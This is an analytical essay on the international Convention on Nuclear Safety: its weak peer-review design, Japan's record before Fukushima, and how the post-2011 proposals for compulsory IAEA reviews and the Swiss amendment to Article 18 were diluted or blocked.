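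Negotiators wrote Article 6 to address the old Soviet-designed plants. The deputy director of the IAEA's nuclear safety division had told GAO that the convention would be technically flawed if it did not cover reactors with known deficiencies, and in May 1993 the experts agreed that it should cover them. Under the article, if a state cannot make the necessary improvements to a plant, "plans should be implemented" to shut it down as soon as practically possible. The timing may take into account the country's energy needs and the social, environmental and economic effects. Washington reports that the drafters softened this wording for states that said they could not afford to close reactors without compensation. The State Department nevertheless told the Senate that a party "must" carry out such plans. Treaties normally use "should" for recommendations and "shall" for duties, and the rest of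 Article 6 uses "shall" for states' obligations.

The convention gives outside experts no right to enter a plant or question its staff. It contains no sanctions and no technical limits, such as a maximum probability of a core melt or a minimum strength for the building around the reactor. Article 29 requires parties that disagree about the treaty to consult one another at a meeting. It sets out no further procedure, although even the 1986 convention provided for arbitration.

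In March 1994 US Senator Bob Graham proposed a penalty for countries that did not abide by the convention. His resolution called for effective safety standards for new and existing plants and a ban on exporting nuclear power technology to those countries. The ban could have hurt them, because many countries bought their reactors and parts abroad. Stoiber answered in his memo that this was an "incentive" convention, intended to help countries reach an acceptable level of safety and "not necessarily to punish them" for falling short.

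The preamble uses the same phrase, "this incentive Convention", without defining it. According to the State Department, countries would join early because the terms were easy, and would then improve through their own efforts and the periodic reviews. In February 1993 the American representative at an IAEA meeting had described the aim as a mandatory process for putting peer pressure on countries with weak safety programmes. The incentive, then, was mostly the wish to avoid embarrassment in front of other countries' experts, so the Convention's effect depended heavily on how the reviews worked.

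### One review cycle

The convention took effect on 24 October 1996, and the parties held their first review meeting in April 1999. The treaty itself says little about procedure, which the parties worked out separately. A cycle lasts about three years:

1. **National report.** Some months before the meeting, each party submits a report that goes through the convention's obligations one by one. It should refer to specific laws, procedures and design criteria. If the state has not met an obligation, the report should describe what it is doing or planning to do about it.
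2. **Written questions.** The other parties read the report and send questions and comments, and the state replies in writing before the meeting.
3. **Country group.** In Vienna the parties divide into groups. Each state presents its report to its own group, whose members discuss it and ask further questions.
4. **Rapporteur's findings.** A rapporteur, an expert who records the group's conclusions, notes good practices and the challenges that the state still has to deal with, then presents them to a meeting of all the parties.
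5. **Next report.** Three years later the state explains what it has done about those challenges, and the other parties can ask again about anything it has left undone.

The parties also adopt a summary report for the public.

The review cycle gives officials a reason to examine their own system regularly, and questions from other countries can help a regulator that wants to argue for more staff or stricter rules. But the reviewers work from documents written by the government under review. The United States suggested that small groups of experts visit countries before each meeting and add their own findings to the national reports. The parties did not make these visits part of the review.

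GAO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in January 1997, describes a plan for groups of five or six countries. According to the US government, the planners meant to put the countries with the five largest fleets (the United States, France, Japan, Britain and Russia) into separate groups. This would spread expertise evenly and give small countries an experienced reviewer, but it would also separate the regulators best able to challenge one another's work. They could still send written questions or, if the parties allowed it, attend as observers.

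### Japan before Fukushima

Japan is the hardest test of the convention's review process because it was a rich country with many reactors and experienced engineers, and the other parties had reviewed it several times before the Fukushima accident.

At the 2008 review meeting, the last before Fukushima, other parties criticised Japan for being slow to overhaul a reporting system in which "falsified inspection data" had come to light, and urged it to review how well its reactors could withstand earthquakes. Bloomberg's *U.S. Said to Join Russia in Blocking Fukushima Safety Response* describes these exchanges, using documents its reporters obtained under a freedom of information law. Both criticisms were reasonable, but the problems were already public. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima plant, had admitted in 2002 to falsifying safety records. In July 2007 an earthquake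 had shaken another of its plants, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, harder than the designers had allowed for.

Japan's next report, in 2010, stated that "Japan has ensured implementation of the CNS". In *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*, Hibbs (2015), a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, contrasts this claim with what the Fukushima accident revealed. Hibbs concludes that Japan had apparently not upheld the convention's standards for licensing, rulemaking and oversight, and singles out Articles 8 and 17.

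Article 8 requires an effective separation between regulating nuclear power and promoting it. Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. The word "effective" was vague enough for Japan to argue that it complied, because the agency had its own staff and legal powers and a separate commission advised the government on safety. But after the Fukushima accident, Japan abolished the agency and in 2012 set up a new regulator outside the ministry.

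Article 17 requires procedures for evaluating the hazards of a site and re-evaluating them as necessary. The Fukushima plant's defences were designed for a tsunami about six metres high, and the one that struck it was about 14 metres. In 2008, TEPCO's own engineers had calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible. The company did not add protection, and it gave the regulator that figure only on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. Japan did have procedures for re-evaluating hazards, so it is debatable whether it breached the article. But it lacked a regulator that would demand such a calculation promptly and act on it, so the failures under Articles 8 and 17 were connected.

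The other parties could not have found TEPCO's figure in a national report, because the regulator did not have it. A compulsory visit might also have missed it, unless the team had a right to see the operator's own studies and thought to ask about tsunamis. The regulator's place inside the ministry, however, was no secret. The parties could have pressed Japan on it at every meeting, but the convention gave them no means of making Japan change it. The meeting that was to review Japan's 2010 report opened in Vienna on 4 April 2011, less than four weeks after the tsunami.

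### Secrecy

Few people outside the meetings knew what the other parties had told Japan in 2008. Article 27 of the convention makes the debates on national reports confidential. Article 25 requires the parties to publish a document on the issues discussed and the conclusions reached, but they adopt it by consensus, so any country can object to a sentence that embarrasses it.

Jean-Pierre Clausner, a former French envoy to the convention, called this opacity "shocking". According to Bloomberg, he wrote in 2005 that "the whole process needs to be reviewed" and that the parties should make significant changes if they wanted the convention to remain useful. The parties first allowed notes of their meetings to be kept that same year. Until then, a delegate checking whether a country had answered an earlier criticism would have had trouble finding a record of that criticism.

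Confidentiality may let a regulator admit to foreign colleagues a weakness that it would never admit to its own parliament or to opponents of nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made a similar argument in 1991, when it told GAO that it did not publish reports of incidents at foreign plants because doing so might stop other countries from sharing them. But a treaty without sanctions depends on pressure, and secrecy excludes the people who could apply most of it. A Japanese newspaper or opposition party, for example, could not use the 2008 criticisms without knowing about them.

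Washington had foreseen another danger in 1997, that reviewers might go easy on a country because they sympathised with its difficulties or hoped for the same treatment in return. They might also tone down their public comments to avoid drawing attention to the dangers of nuclear energy. Washington still favoured a collegial process, but thought the parties would have to reach hard conclusions and "should not refrain from naming names".

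### Evidence that peer review changed anything

The convention succeeded in getting states to join. By March 1997 Russia, Bulgaria, Lithuania, Slovakia, Hungary and the Czech Republic had ratified it. The United States, which had done much to shape the terms, had signed but not yet ratified. By February 2015, according to Hibbs, every country with nuclear power plants except Iran belonged. The French regulator ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) reports that the meeting brought together 87 parties in April 2026. A treaty with detailed standards and inspectors would probably have attracted fewer members, at least at first.

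It is harder to establish whether membership made plants safer. Washington makes the fullest case that it would, arguing that engineers and regulators care about their standing among colleagues, and that a government may accept criticism from foreign experts that it would resent from an international authority. Discussion among peers can also make vague duties more specific, for example by showing a country what others mean by an independent regulator. Washington expected states to get used to answering for their safety records, so that they might later accept stricter obligations. However, the study appeared two years before the first review meeting, so it explains how peer review could work but cannot show that it did.

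The later evidence consists mostly of opinions. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2010) found that most member countries thought the convention strengthened safety worldwide. The finding rests partly on a survey that GAO ran from October to December 2009, to which half of the recipients replied. Respondents represented the governments under review, and those who valued the process may have been more likely to reply. Their opinions are still useful evidence, because they had seen the meetings and few others had. But the Fukushima accident happened little more than a year after the survey ended, and the same process had reviewed Japan's safety system beforehand without getting its main weaknesses corrected. Hibbs thinks that the convention may well have raised countries' aspirations and contributed to higher standards, but that nobody can really quantify its success.

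The old Soviet-designed reactors allow a rough comparison between the convention and the European Union's membership conditions. Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia joined the convention early, and Article 6 urged them to improve their plants or plan to close them. They shut down eight of these reactors between 2002 and 2009 because the European Union had made closure by set dates a condition of membership. The convention's reviews in Vienna may have helped to spread the view that the reactors were unsafe, but the convention could not offer a reward like membership.

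## The 2011 proposals for compulsory safety reviews

Three months after the Fukushima accident, ministers met in Vienna to discuss how to prevent another one. Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's Director General, had called the conference, which ran from 20 to 24 June 2011 and drew more than a thousand participants. Amano, Switzerland and Russia each proposed stricter international rules. Amano and Switzerland wanted to end each government's right to decide whether outside experts review its plants. Russia focused on safety standards and accident reporting.

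### The three plans

Amano presented his plan in the opening speech. Countries with nuclear power would consent in advance to reviews of any of their plants. The IAEA would then choose plants at random and examine about one in ten worldwide over three years. It would share the reports with all its member states and send follow-up missions to check that the hosts had acted on the advice. Advance consent required no change to any treaty, so Amano hoped to start within 12 to 18 months.

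In a working paper for the conference, Switzerland (2011) proposed that the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS) adopt a protocol, or supplementary treaty, requiring OSART missions on plant operation, IRRS missions on the regulator, and missions to review plant design. The IAEA would draw up the schedule, starting with the plants that had run longest. It would also publish the reports and, in agreement with the national regulator, set deadlines for carrying out the recommendations. If a state did not carry them out, the Director General would inform the other member states.

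Russia's plan came from Sergei Kirienko, the head of the state nuclear company Rosatom. In *Statement by the Director-General, State Atomic Energy Corporation "Rosatom"* (2011), he proposed amending the CNS so that countries would have to keep their plants at least as safe as the IAEA standards require. He also wanted the 1986 Early Notification Convention to specify when a state must report an accident and what the report must contain.

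| | Amano | Switzerland | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Advance consent by each state | A protocol to the CNS | Amendments to the CNS and the Early Notification Convention |
| Outside review | One plant in ten every three years | Every regulator and, eventually, every plant every ten years | Random "stress tests" of plants in countries that wanted them |
| Choice of plant | By the IAEA, at random | By the IAEA after consulting the state, oldest plants first | At random among willing countries |
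| IAEA standards | States should firmly commit to applying them | Reviews would help states to apply them | A legal minimum |
| Reports | Open to all IAEA members | Open to the public | Countries exchange test results |
| If a state ignores the advice | A follow-up mission | A deadline, a follow-up mission, then notice to all IAEA members | No provision |

The Swiss plan went furthest, but states could not adopt the protocol before August 2012, when the CNS parties were due to hold an extraordinary meeting about Fukushima, and it would bind only those that joined. Amano's plan could start sooner, but it relied on states keeping their word to admit the team when the draw picked one of their plants. Amano did not say what would happen if a government refused.

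Russia's plan had become weaker by the day after Kirienko's speech, when the IAEA received Russia's formal amendments to the CNS. *Final Summary Report* (Li, Borchardt and Majerus, 2012), the report of the 2012 meeting, was published with the text of the amendments. Instead of setting a legal minimum, they would have required states to inspect their plants "taking into account IAEA safety standards". A government could take a standard into account and still decide not to follow it. The amendments used firmer language for countries about to build their first plant, which would have to prepare "in conformity with IAEA recommendations". Russia already had nuclear plants, but it sold reactors to several of these countries.

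The Russian proposal on notification would have filled a gap in the 1986 convention, which sets no deadline in hours. A few days later, Mikhail Lysenko, Rosatom's director of international cooperation, explained in *Is the Nuclear Renaissance Over?* that a state would have to notify others within a very short time and give a first estimate of the accident's seriousness on the international seven-point scale. Amano had just told the conference that this scale had been an ineffective way to communicate about Fukushima, so the deadline was probably the more useful half of the proposal.

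### What random reviews could deter

Amano argued that operators would have an extra incentive to run their plants safely if they knew any plant might be chosen for review. The world had about 440 working reactors, so reviewing one in ten would have meant 44 in each three-year cycle, or roughly 15 a year. The IAEA had carried out 174 OSART missions in the 30 years to June 2013, just under six a year, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *OSART Works to Help Member States* (2013). One mission can cover two reactors at the same site, but the agency would still have needed many more experts.

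If the IAEA drew a tenth of the world's reactors at random in each three-year cycle, regardless of earlier draws, a given reactor would have a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of at least one review in twelve years. After thirty years, about 35% of reactors would still not have been reviewed. A fixed rota at the same pace would have reached every reactor by then, but each operator would have known years ahead when the team was coming.

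The odds of a review were much higher for a company or country with many reactors. TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima plant, had 17 reactors in early 2011, so there was an 83% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁷) that at least one of them would be reviewed in a given cycle. The United States had 104 and could have expected about ten reviews in each cycle.

Random selection would have stopped governments from steering reviewers towards their best plants. It might also have discouraged neglect that an OSART team would notice, such as poor maintenance or weak emergency training, because every IAEA member could have read the report. But the pressure on any single reactor would have been modest. Each would have had a nine in ten chance of no visit in a given cycle, and a bad report would have carried no fine and could not have forced the plant to close. A company reluctant to pay for a higher sea wall would have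 had little reason to build one.

Reviewers can also miss a weakness or fail to get it corrected. An IRRS mission had visited Japan in 2007, yet the regulator was still inside the industry ministry when the tsunami struck. Amano's speech mentioned reviews of plant operation, emergency preparedness and the regulator, but not of a plant's design or site. Conference participants suggested adding both, according to the IAEA's *Chairpersons' Summaries* (2011). A site review would have been more likely than an OSART mission to point out the tsunami risk at Fukushima, provided that TEPCO showed the team its calculations.

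### How the Action Plan changed

The ministers adopted a declaration on the first day of the conference. Diplomats had agreed on its text in five rounds of talks beforehand, so it did not respond to Amano's speech. In it, the ministers "underline the benefits" of periodic reviews by international experts but do not promise to accept any (IAEA, 2011). They also asked Amano to write an action plan by September.

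Participants in the working sessions went further and suggested making OSART, IRRS and emergency preparedness reviews compulsory for every country running or building a nuclear power plant. They also discussed publishing the names of states that had not yet taken part. The IAEA reported that Amano's proposals had broad support, and that many delegates wanted them to form the core of the plan.

The IAEA sent member states a first draft on 11 August and consulted them on 18 and 25 August. Dahl's *UN atom body wants wider nuclear safety checks* reported that under this draft the agency would have checked ten per cent of the world's reactors over three years. The second draft dropped that target, but all countries with nuclear power programmes would still have hosted missions. A European diplomat called this draft "middle ground" in the Reuters story *IAEA seeks safety checks in all atomic* (2011).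 The third draft, dated 29 August, made the missions explicitly voluntary. The table shows the changes, mostly as reported in Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011).

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Draft of 29 August |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews in general | Countries would "commit to periodically invite" them | Countries would be "strongly encouraged to voluntarily host" them |
| OSART missions | Each nuclear country would host at least one in three years | The same, with the word "voluntarily" added |
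| Number of reactors | Ten per cent in three years (first draft) | No target |
| The plan's importance | "a significant step forward in strengthening nuclear safety" | Sentence deleted |

The essential parts of Amano's plan were that states would have to accept reviews and that the IAEA would choose the plants. The second draft kept some of the obligation but not the IAEA's choice of plants, since governments would commit to inviting a team but still decide when to invite it and where to send it. The third draft dropped both parts. Less than six months after the accident, one Western diplomat told Reuters that people were less willing to act together "as thoughts of Fukushima fade slightly".

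The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the Action Plan on 13 September, and the General Conference endorsed it on 22 September, both by consensus. The adopted text, quoted in the UK government's *IAEA Action Plan UK progress report* (2013), kept the phrase "strongly encouraged to voluntarily host". The plan called for each state with nuclear power plants to host an OSART mission within three years, starting with older plants, and to host IRRS missions regularly. The agency would publish where and when missions had taken place. In a statement the IAEA (2011) released that day, Amano said that greater transparency was at the core of the plan and would give states more incentive to carry it out, whereas in June he had expected the incentive to come from the chance of being picked for a review.

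### The states on each side

Germany, France, Switzerland, Canada, Denmark and Singapore told the Board they were disappointed, according to Eco-Business' *IAEA states back post-Fukushima nuclear safety plan*. The United States, India, China and Pakistan opposed any move towards compulsory outside inspections. In AFP's *Post-Fukushima UN 'action plan' approved* (2011), diplomats said that American pressure had done most to weaken Amano's proposals, and some also blamed China. The diplomats were unnamed and may have had their own reasons to blame Washington, but American officials publicly defended the same position.

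The states that wanted more pointed out that accidents have effects across borders, and Switzerland argued that every country therefore has an interest in how well the others apply the IAEA standards. The conference had heard that voluntary reviews left gaps, because some states had never asked for one and others had received advice but no follow-up visit. *Atomic Agency Agrees to 'Watered-down' Nuclear Safety Tests* (Lynch, 2011) reports that Canada's representative told the Board the plan would look like "a timid response", with few new commitments and little extra peer review. Switzerland called the plan "a considerable step backwards" from what many states had wanted in June.

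This group was stronger than the one that had asked for binding rules after Chernobyl. Germany was again a member, though it had just decided to close all its reactors by 2022. The group now also included France, which had the world's second-largest fleet, exported reactors, and had opposed an international inspectorate in 1986. On the day the General Conference endorsed the plan, President Nicolas Sarkozy called at the United Nations for mandatory safety inspections. Part of what these countries wanted would have changed little for the Europeans. Switzerland noted in 2012 that the countries in the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association were already legally required to let outsiders review their regulators. Compulsory reviews of plants would have been a bigger change.

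The American case was mainly about who should be responsible for safety. Energy Secretary Steven Chu told the General Conference that countries must "maintain the central role of national regulators and plant operators". This is a reasonable objection to the Swiss deadlines, which would have given the IAEA a say in when a plant made changes, but a weaker one to Amano's plan, under which reviewers would only have given advice.

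The American ambassador to the IAEA, Glyn Davies, also wanted countries to finish their own safety assessments first, act on the results and use existing treaties and programmes. Later events partly support this view. By 2015, without a new treaty or compulsory missions, every CNS party with nuclear power plants had reported on how its plants would cope with extreme natural events, and many had added equipment such as mobile generators and pumps. But a national assessment is unreliable if the regulator checking it is weak, as Japan had shown.

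According to Lysenko, Argentina and Brazil feared instead that the leading nuclear countries would impose particular technologies or rigid standards on countries that were still developing nuclear energy. A detailed standard can favour companies whose designs already meet it, and Argentina's reactors used heavy water, unlike most of the world's. Yet in the 1983 survey, both countries were among the nine that had endorsed or required the IAEA standards. They seem to have objected less to the existing standards than to losing control over how they would apply them. This concern applied more to Russia's legal minimum than to advisory reviews, although review teams also assess against the IAEA standards.

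### Norbert Pelzer's warning

The German lawyer Norbert Pelzer (2011) argued in *Does the Fukushima Nuclear Incident Require a Revision of the International Legal* that failed attempts to improve a treaty "harm and weaken the existing regime", which gave the conference a reason to be careful even if it wanted stronger rules. He thought states should try only if they had a clear goal and were very likely to succeed. States had needed to build a legal system almost from nothing after Chernobyl, but by 2011 they already had the CNS, so Pelzer saw no urgent need for legal action and wanted a full analysis of the accident first.

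Pelzer also argued that before making the CNS stricter, lawyers would need "sound proof" that a more binding treaty would work better, and evidence that states would probably accept it. But nobody could prove how a stricter nuclear safety treaty would perform, because none had ever existed. It would also have been hard to prove that the existing approach worked, since five review meetings had not corrected the weaknesses of Japan's regulator.

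Waiting for a full analysis of Fukushima would also have left few governments feeling any pressure to act by the time it was finished. The CNS parties later noted that a comprehensive analysis could take up to ten years, and diplomats were already describing a loss of interest after six months.

The warning about failed amendments is harder to judge. A public defeat can show that most parties are content with weak rules, and it uses up time that officials could spend reviewing one another. Failure did not drive states away from the CNS, which had 72 parties when Pelzer spoke. In April 2026, 87 parties took part in its review meeting. But the number of parties is little guide to how frankly they criticise one another, which was more likely to suffer.

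Pelzer defended the existing system, but he also suggested that states consider giving experts chosen by the IAEA or another international body a compulsory part in national licensing and control. This would have gone further than Amano's reviews, because outsiders would have helped decide whether a plant could operate. Pelzer asked whether states would accept such a duty, but did not answer.

### The extraordinary meeting of August 2012

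The CNS parties held their extraordinary meeting in Vienna from 27 to 31 August 2012. Sixty-four of the 75 parties attended, and they had two sets of amendments to consider. Russia had submitted one set in June 2011, which included a new rule requiring plant designs to allow for several hazards striking together, as the earthquake and tsunami had at Fukushima.

Switzerland had replaced its protocol with amendments to the convention, which it submitted in April 2012. Under these amendments, each party would take "the appropriate steps" to ensure that external experts reviewed its regulator and the design and operation of its plants, and checked whether they complied with the IAEA's requirements. This would have given the IAEA standards the formal role that the convention's negotiators had refused them. Switzerland also wanted parties to publish their national reports and the questions they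 received, and it proposed deleting the clause that keeps the debates confidential.

The Swiss had weakened their proposal in other respects. The amendments required "periodic" reviews of regulators and plant operation but no longer set an interval of ten years. They contained no IAEA schedule, no deadlines for acting on advice and no provision for notifying other states when a government ignored it. The external experts did not have to come from the IAEA, so a government might have chosen its own.

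Even these milder amendments faced a difficult procedure. Under Article 32 of the CNS, the parties can adopt an amendment by consensus. Without consensus, two thirds of those present and voting can send it to a diplomatic conference, where it needs the support of two thirds of all parties if consensus fails again. It then takes effect only for the parties that have ratified it, and only after three quarters have done so. Abstentions count as votes, so about 22 of the delegations in Vienna could have blocked the referral to a conference by abstaining.

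At the meeting, the parties neither adopted the amendments nor sent them to a diplomatic conference. They set up a working group on "effectiveness and transparency", which would report to the next review meeting in 2014. It was to list actions that would strengthen the CNS and consider proposals to amend it "where necessary", including the Swiss and Russian ones. This kept the proposals under consideration but postponed any decision for more than a year and a half. The group was also open to all parties, including opponents of compulsory review. Russia still wanted to amend the convention at this point but later opposed doing so.

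The parties did agree on some smaller changes. Revised guidelines encouraged them to refer to the IAEA standards in their national reports, and they agreed that their next reports should cover the results of any peer reviews. The meeting also considered a list of objectives, which Li and colleagues attached to their report. The list encourages each party with an operating plant to "host, as appropriate," a review of its regulator, and to host regular reviews of how its plants are run. It also notes that the IAEA standards are not legally binding unless a country's own law makes them so.

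### How many states invited missions

The Action Plan asked every state with nuclear power plants to host an OSART mission by September 2014. Reuters counted 29 such states. In the first eleven months, the IAEA carried out seven missions in six of them (IAEA, 2012). In May 2013, Amano told plant operators that requests for OSART missions "do not appear to have increased" since the accident and that several countries had still not asked for one (Dalton, 2013, *IAEA Head Calls On Nuclear Plants To Ask For Osart Missions*).

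A month later, at a seminar for the programme's thirtieth anniversary, Amano said that countries had "committed themselves to voluntarily host" at least one mission. Hibbs, the Carnegie analyst, had told AFP in September 2011 that states would probably not carry out the plan because they had not committed to it. The plan's wording allowed both readings, and a government that did not invite a mission was not breaking a promise.

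The IAEA (2015) published its final report on the plan after the three-year period had ended. The agency found that interest in its reviews had grown significantly, but that "a number of Member States" had yet to host any and others had not requested them for their older plants. The passage does not name these states, although the 2011 conference had discussed doing so. In the last year the report covers, OSART teams visited one plant each in France, Hungary, Japan, the Netherlands, Russia and the United States.

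Reviews of regulators were more popular. The IAEA said in 2012 that it was struggling to find enough experts to meet the demand for IRRS missions. It had an agreement with the European Commission to organise one in each European Union country every ten years, with that country's consent. In the year to mid-2015 it carried out nine full missions and seven follow-ups. Only five of the nine full missions went to countries with a nuclear power plant on their territory, including India, which had opposed compulsory inspections. The other four went to Cameroon, Croatia, Malta and Zimbabwe.

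Japan's case shows how much control a voluntary system gives the host country over timing. Amano had asked for a new review of the Japanese regulator in 2012. Japan replaced its regulator that year, and the new body had good reason to want time before a review. The IAEA sent a preparatory team in July 2015 and planned the full mission for early 2016, almost five years after the Fukushima accident.

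The longer record shows no lasting increase in plant reviews. The IAEA brochure *Operational Safety Review Team (OSART)* gives a total of 213 missions by May 2022, 39 more than in June 2013. That is between four and five a year, compared with nearly six a year over the programme's first three decades. Pandemic travel restrictions in 2020 and 2021 account for some of the decline. Amano's plan would have covered about 130 reactors between June 2013 and May 2022.

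States still host the missions. The IAEA's *Peer Review and Advisory Services Calendar* lists OSART visits in the first half of 2025 to China, France, the Netherlands and Russia. World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews* reported that Greg Rzentkowski, the IAEA's director of nuclear installation safety, said follow-up visits find a strong commitment to improvement. This is encouraging, but it covers only plants that invite reviewers, and their managers may already have been the most willing to improve. In the same statement, the IAEA urged countries that had not hosted a mission in recent years to do so.

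## The Swiss amendment of 2013 to 2015

In December 2013 Switzerland set aside its campaign for compulsory review and proposed a binding standard instead. The amendments to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that it proposed in 2012 would have obliged states to let external experts examine their regulators and plants. The new proposal set an objective for the design of nuclear power plants and did not mention experts, visits or the publication of reports. Each government would still have judged its own compliance and answered questions from the other parties at review meetings.

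This request was harder for states to refuse because they had already endorsed most of its substance. At their extraordinary meeting in August 2012, the CNS parties had agreed that the design, construction and operation of plants should aim to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid contamination outside the site. They had also agreed that regulators should apply these aims when looking for improvements at existing plants. Emma Durand-Poudret, a French doctoral student in nuclear law, traces this history in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 95* (2015). Switzerland wanted to turn this non-binding conclusion into a treaty obligation.

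### The addition to Article 18

Article 18 of the CNS calls for several layers of protection against a release, but it doesn't specify how much contamination a plant's design should rule out. Switzerland proposed adding two sentences, which the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) on the later conference reproduces. The first would have required anyone designing and building a nuclear power plant to aim at preventing accidents and, if one happened, at limiting its effects and avoiding "releases of radionuclides causing long-term off-site contamination". The second provided that "these objectives shall also be applied to existing plants" in order to "identify and implement appropriate safety improvements".

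Applying the amendment to new plants was fairly uncontroversial, because reactor companies were already designing for what it required. Newer designs such as the French EPR include a structure that catches and cools molten fuel, which is hard to add beneath a reactor built in the 1970s. If the fuel melts in an older boiling water reactor like those at Fukushima, steam can build up until the operators have to release some of it to save the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. Radioactive material escapes with the steam unless filters catch it.

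The dispute was therefore about backfitting, or adding newer safety features to existing plants. Swiss officials described the amendment's requirements in mild terms. At a presentation in Vienna in March 2014, they said states would have to review existing plants periodically with the latest methods and improve them as far as was technically feasible and appropriate. The French regulator, then called ASN, likewise described the new objectives as a benchmark for existing reactors "as far as is reasonably achievable".

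The amendment contained neither limit. It required only that the improvements be "appropriate", whereas Article 6, the existing rule on old plants, calls for "reasonably practicable" ones and for plans to shut down any plant that a state cannot upgrade. A lawyer could read the two articles together to mean that an old reactor far short of the new objective ought to close. According to Hibbs, the Carnegie analyst, countries with older reactors made this argument and said that equipping the plants with state-of-the-art features would be prohibitively expensive and in some cases impossible.

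Other features of the text made it weaker than its opponents suggested. It set objectives but no numerical limits, and it gave nobody the power to decide that a plant had failed to meet the objectives. Durand-Poudret lists the addition as a new item under the opening words of Article 18, which require a state only to "take the appropriate steps". A government could have argued that new pumps and generators were appropriate steps for an old plant.

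Switzerland also suggested the more drastic step of stopping countries from building any more "Generation II" reactors, the type that makes up most of the world's fleet. The term has no precise definition, and according to World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change*, the idea was dropped during the early discussions. The sentence on existing plants stayed in the text, though several parties told the 2014 review meeting that they could not easily turn such a general aim into regulations. They tasked the IAEA with working out technical criteria.

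### How many states it needed

The amendment had to go through the same procedure as the 2012 proposals, set out in Article 32 of the treaty. By the time of the conference, the CNS had 77 parties, including Euratom, the European Union's nuclear energy community, which had no vote beyond those of its member states. The first row of the table counts only the 69 parties that attended the 2014 meeting, assuming they all voted. The other rows count all 77 parties.

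| Step | Requirement | Parties needed | Parties that could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer the amendment to a conference | Two thirds of the parties present and voting, with abstentions counted as votes | 46 of 69 | 24 |
| Adopt it at the conference | Consensus or, failing that, two thirds of all parties | 52 of 77 | 26 |
| Bring it into force | Ratification by three quarters of all parties | 58 of 77 | 20 |
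| Bind a particular state | That state's own ratification | 1 | The state itself |

Adopting the amendment at the conference was harder than winning the vote to hold the conference, because absent parties counted against adoption. Seventy states attended in February 2015, and the amendment would have failed if about 19 of them had voted against it or abstained.

The European Union's 28 members and Switzerland could supply 29 of the 52 votes required for adoption. The other 23 had to come from about half of the remaining 47 states. That was possible, since many of those states had no reactors and the amendment would have placed no burden on them. But 58 parties then had to ratify it, so any 20 could block it by not ratifying. Even if it had taken effect, it would have bound only the states that ratified it, so the United States, with the world's largest reactor fleet, could have stayed out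 and remained a full member under the old text.

### The vote of April 2014

According to Bloomberg, Switzerland consulted engineers, regulators and diplomats from more than 50 countries before it submitted the amendment. The IAEA sent the text to the parties on 19 December 2013, 95 days before the next review meeting. The treaty requires at least 90 days' notice. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision issuing directives to the Commission for the negotiation of amendments* (2014) authorised the European Commission to negotiate changes to the convention, and noted that the parties had not amended it since it took effect in 1996.

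Participants at the review meeting, held from 24 March to 4 April 2014, did not agree on the amendment, but the required two thirds voted to send it to a diplomatic conference within a year. WENRA, the association of Western European regulators, called the majority "comfortable" and credited the unanimous support of the European parties. In ENSI's *Switzerland achieves majority in favour of improving the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2014), Hans Wanner, who headed both WENRA and the Swiss regulator ENSI, reported that all parties accepted the proposal as one of the main lessons of Fukushima, but that some resisted any change to the treaty.

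American officials complained that the Europeans had ambushed them by calling a vote. Switzerland had followed the treaty's rules and given the required notice, so the complaint was about custom. CNS parties were used to settling matters by consensus, and a vote showed publicly who was in the minority. The vote also made the United States more determined to prevent another one.

### Rafael Grossi's working group

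To prepare for the conference, the parties set up an informal working group chaired by Rafael Grossi, Argentina's ambassador in Vienna, who became the IAEA's Director General in 2019. The group first met on 3 July 2014 and held at least eight sessions by 5 February 2015, as well as many private consultations. Fourteen countries and the European Commission gave presentations comparing the Swiss text with their plans for their own plants.

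The group's most important decision was that the conference should proceed by consensus. The treaty tells a conference to make every effort to reach consensus, but allows a vote if that effort fails. Once the parties had agreed to rely on consensus, a single opponent could prevent the amendment's adoption, however many others supported it. The IAEA report does not record who pressed for this, but it suited the opponents better than the supporters, who had won the only vote so far.

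Switzerland continued to lobby the other parties for its text, as its regulator announced on 3 October in ENSI's *Switzerland is lobbying to introduce stricter safety provisions for nuclear power plants* (2014). The dispute became public later that month, after the group met on 13 and 14 October and all parties consulted on 15 October. Eight European and American diplomats told Bloomberg anonymously that the United States and Russia were working together to stop the amendment. Relations between the two countries were at their worst since the Cold War because of the conflict in Ukraine, yet the Russian envoy, Oleg Postnikov, praised the American envoy, Eliot Kang, for arguing against the proposal.

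### The American case

The United States said it wanted safer plants but argued that amending the treaty was a bad way to get them. Dahl's *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step* quoted a senior State Department official as saying, "You are trying to drop a Ferrari engine into a Volkswagen." The official added that if countries wanted a new car, they should buy one. The convention rested on general duties and friendly criticism, and the official thought a specific obligation would damage it.

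The argument about delay had the most evidence behind it. An amendment would not have taken effect for years, and some parties might never have ratified it. The closest precedent was the 2005 amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, a treaty on guarding such material against theft and sabotage. That amendment needed ratification by only two thirds of the parties, while the Swiss amendment would have needed three quarters, yet it was still not in force ten years later. The United States did not complete its ratification until 31 July 2015, and the last countries needed to bring the amendment into force joined in April 2016, according to *Statement by National Security Advisor Susan E. Rice*.

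However, the pace of ratification depends partly on what powerful governments do. The Nuclear Security Summit's *Status of the 2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection* (2016) records that 78 countries had ratified that amendment since April 2009. The United States was urging others to join and offering them help. It could have done the same for the Swiss amendment, so the slow ratification that American officials predicted was partly within their own government's control. Governments could also have begun to improve their plants while their parliaments considered the amendment.

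The amendment would probably have been difficult to ratify in the United States. In 1995 the State Department assured the U.S. Senate that the original convention required no new legislation because American law already met its terms. The State Department would have struggled to give the same assurance about an amendment whose meaning for old plants was disputed.

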